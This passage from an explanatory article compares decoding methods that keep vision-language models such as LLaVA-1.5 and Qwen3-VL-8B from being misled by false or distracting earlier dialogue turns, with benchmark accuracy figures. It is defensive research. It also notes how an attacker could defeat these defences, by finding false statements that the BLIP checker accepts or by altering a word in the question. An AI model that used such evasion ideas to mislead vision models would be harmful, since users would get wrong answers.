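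$$\mathbf{z} = \alpha \mathbf{z}_0 + (1 - \alpha)\mathbf{z}_H.$$

In the example of the person with black hair, a model called the hair red after an exchange about a red drink. Suppose "black" scores 2 and "red" scores 0 without the exchange, while "black" scores 1 and "red" scores 3 with it. With $\alpha = 0.25$, "red" still wins by 2.25 to 1.25. With $\alpha = 0.6$, "black" wins by 1.6 to 1.2.

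The program sets $\alpha$ for each token by comparing its prediction with one computed from the question alone. If the image changes the prediction a lot, the question is presumably about the image, so the program raises $\alpha$.

This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 14.96% to 32.84%, still far below the 71.24% it reached without dialogue. To check that the model could still use its history, Zhong and colleagues put a six-digit number into an earlier reply and asked for it later. Accuracy fell only from 92.84% to 91.54%. But no image could conflict with the number, so the test provides little evidence about questions where both the image and the history are relevant.

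*Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy on a harder test. When the dialogue history was true, residual visual decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.74% to 83.87%. The paper's own method reduces the influence of only those earlier answers that seem to conflict with the image.

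A small separate model, BLIP, first compares each earlier answer with alternatives of the same type, such as "red" with other colours. If the image supports the alternatives better on average, the main model pays much less attention to that answer. This gives a refined set of scores, $\mathbf{z}_{ref}$. The main model also makes a prediction, $\mathbf{z}_{vis}$, from the earlier questions without any of their answers, with the picture softened outside the region most relevant to the current question. With the published settings, the final scores are

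$$\mathbf{z}_{ref} + 0.75\,\mathbf{z}_{vis} + 3.5\,(\mathbf{z}_{ref} - \mathbf{z}_H).$$

The last term favours words whose scores rise when the doubtful answers lose influence. The table shows the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the five-turn dialogues of VisDiaHalBench, in percent:

| Method | No dialogue | True dialogue | Misleading dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 80.86 | 88.44 | 54.62 |
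| Residual visual decoding | 80.86 | 82.04 | 76.90 |
| Weakening doubtful answers | 81.52 | 87.10 | 80.66 |

Misleading dialogue lowers the unprotected model's score by 26 points, and the new method recovers nearly all of them while keeping most of the benefit of a true history. Unlike adversarial instruction tuning, it requires no retraining, but the main model must make three predictions per token. The results were weaker on a benchmark with only one earlier exchange, where the method raised LLaVA-1.5's score after a misleading history from 14.72% to 48.34%, compared with 77.30% without dialogue.

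BLIP can score only some answers, such as yes or no, colours, counts and positions. More importantly, the misleading histories in both benchmarks contain false answers, and Li and colleagues did not test dialogues that are true but distracting, like many of those in EvalDial. In the hair example, the drink really is red, so BLIP should support that answer and the program would leave it unchanged. Only the prediction made without earlier answers could then move the model back towards "black". An attacker who knew the method could also look for a false statement that BLIP accepts.

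Telling the model to check the image has had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply in the middle of six-turn misleading dialogues and recovered considerably in the last turn, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. But when Zhong and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to answer based on the image, its accuracy after a false description fell slightly, to 13.41%.

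A difference between the answers with and without the dialogue also doesn't show which one is right. A follow-up such as "About how many?" is unclear without the earlier turns, so the answer given without them will often be wrong. If the attacker has changed only a word in the current question, both runs include that word. The model can then answer "No" to "Are any of them retailers?" both times, and comparing the answers won't reveal the error.
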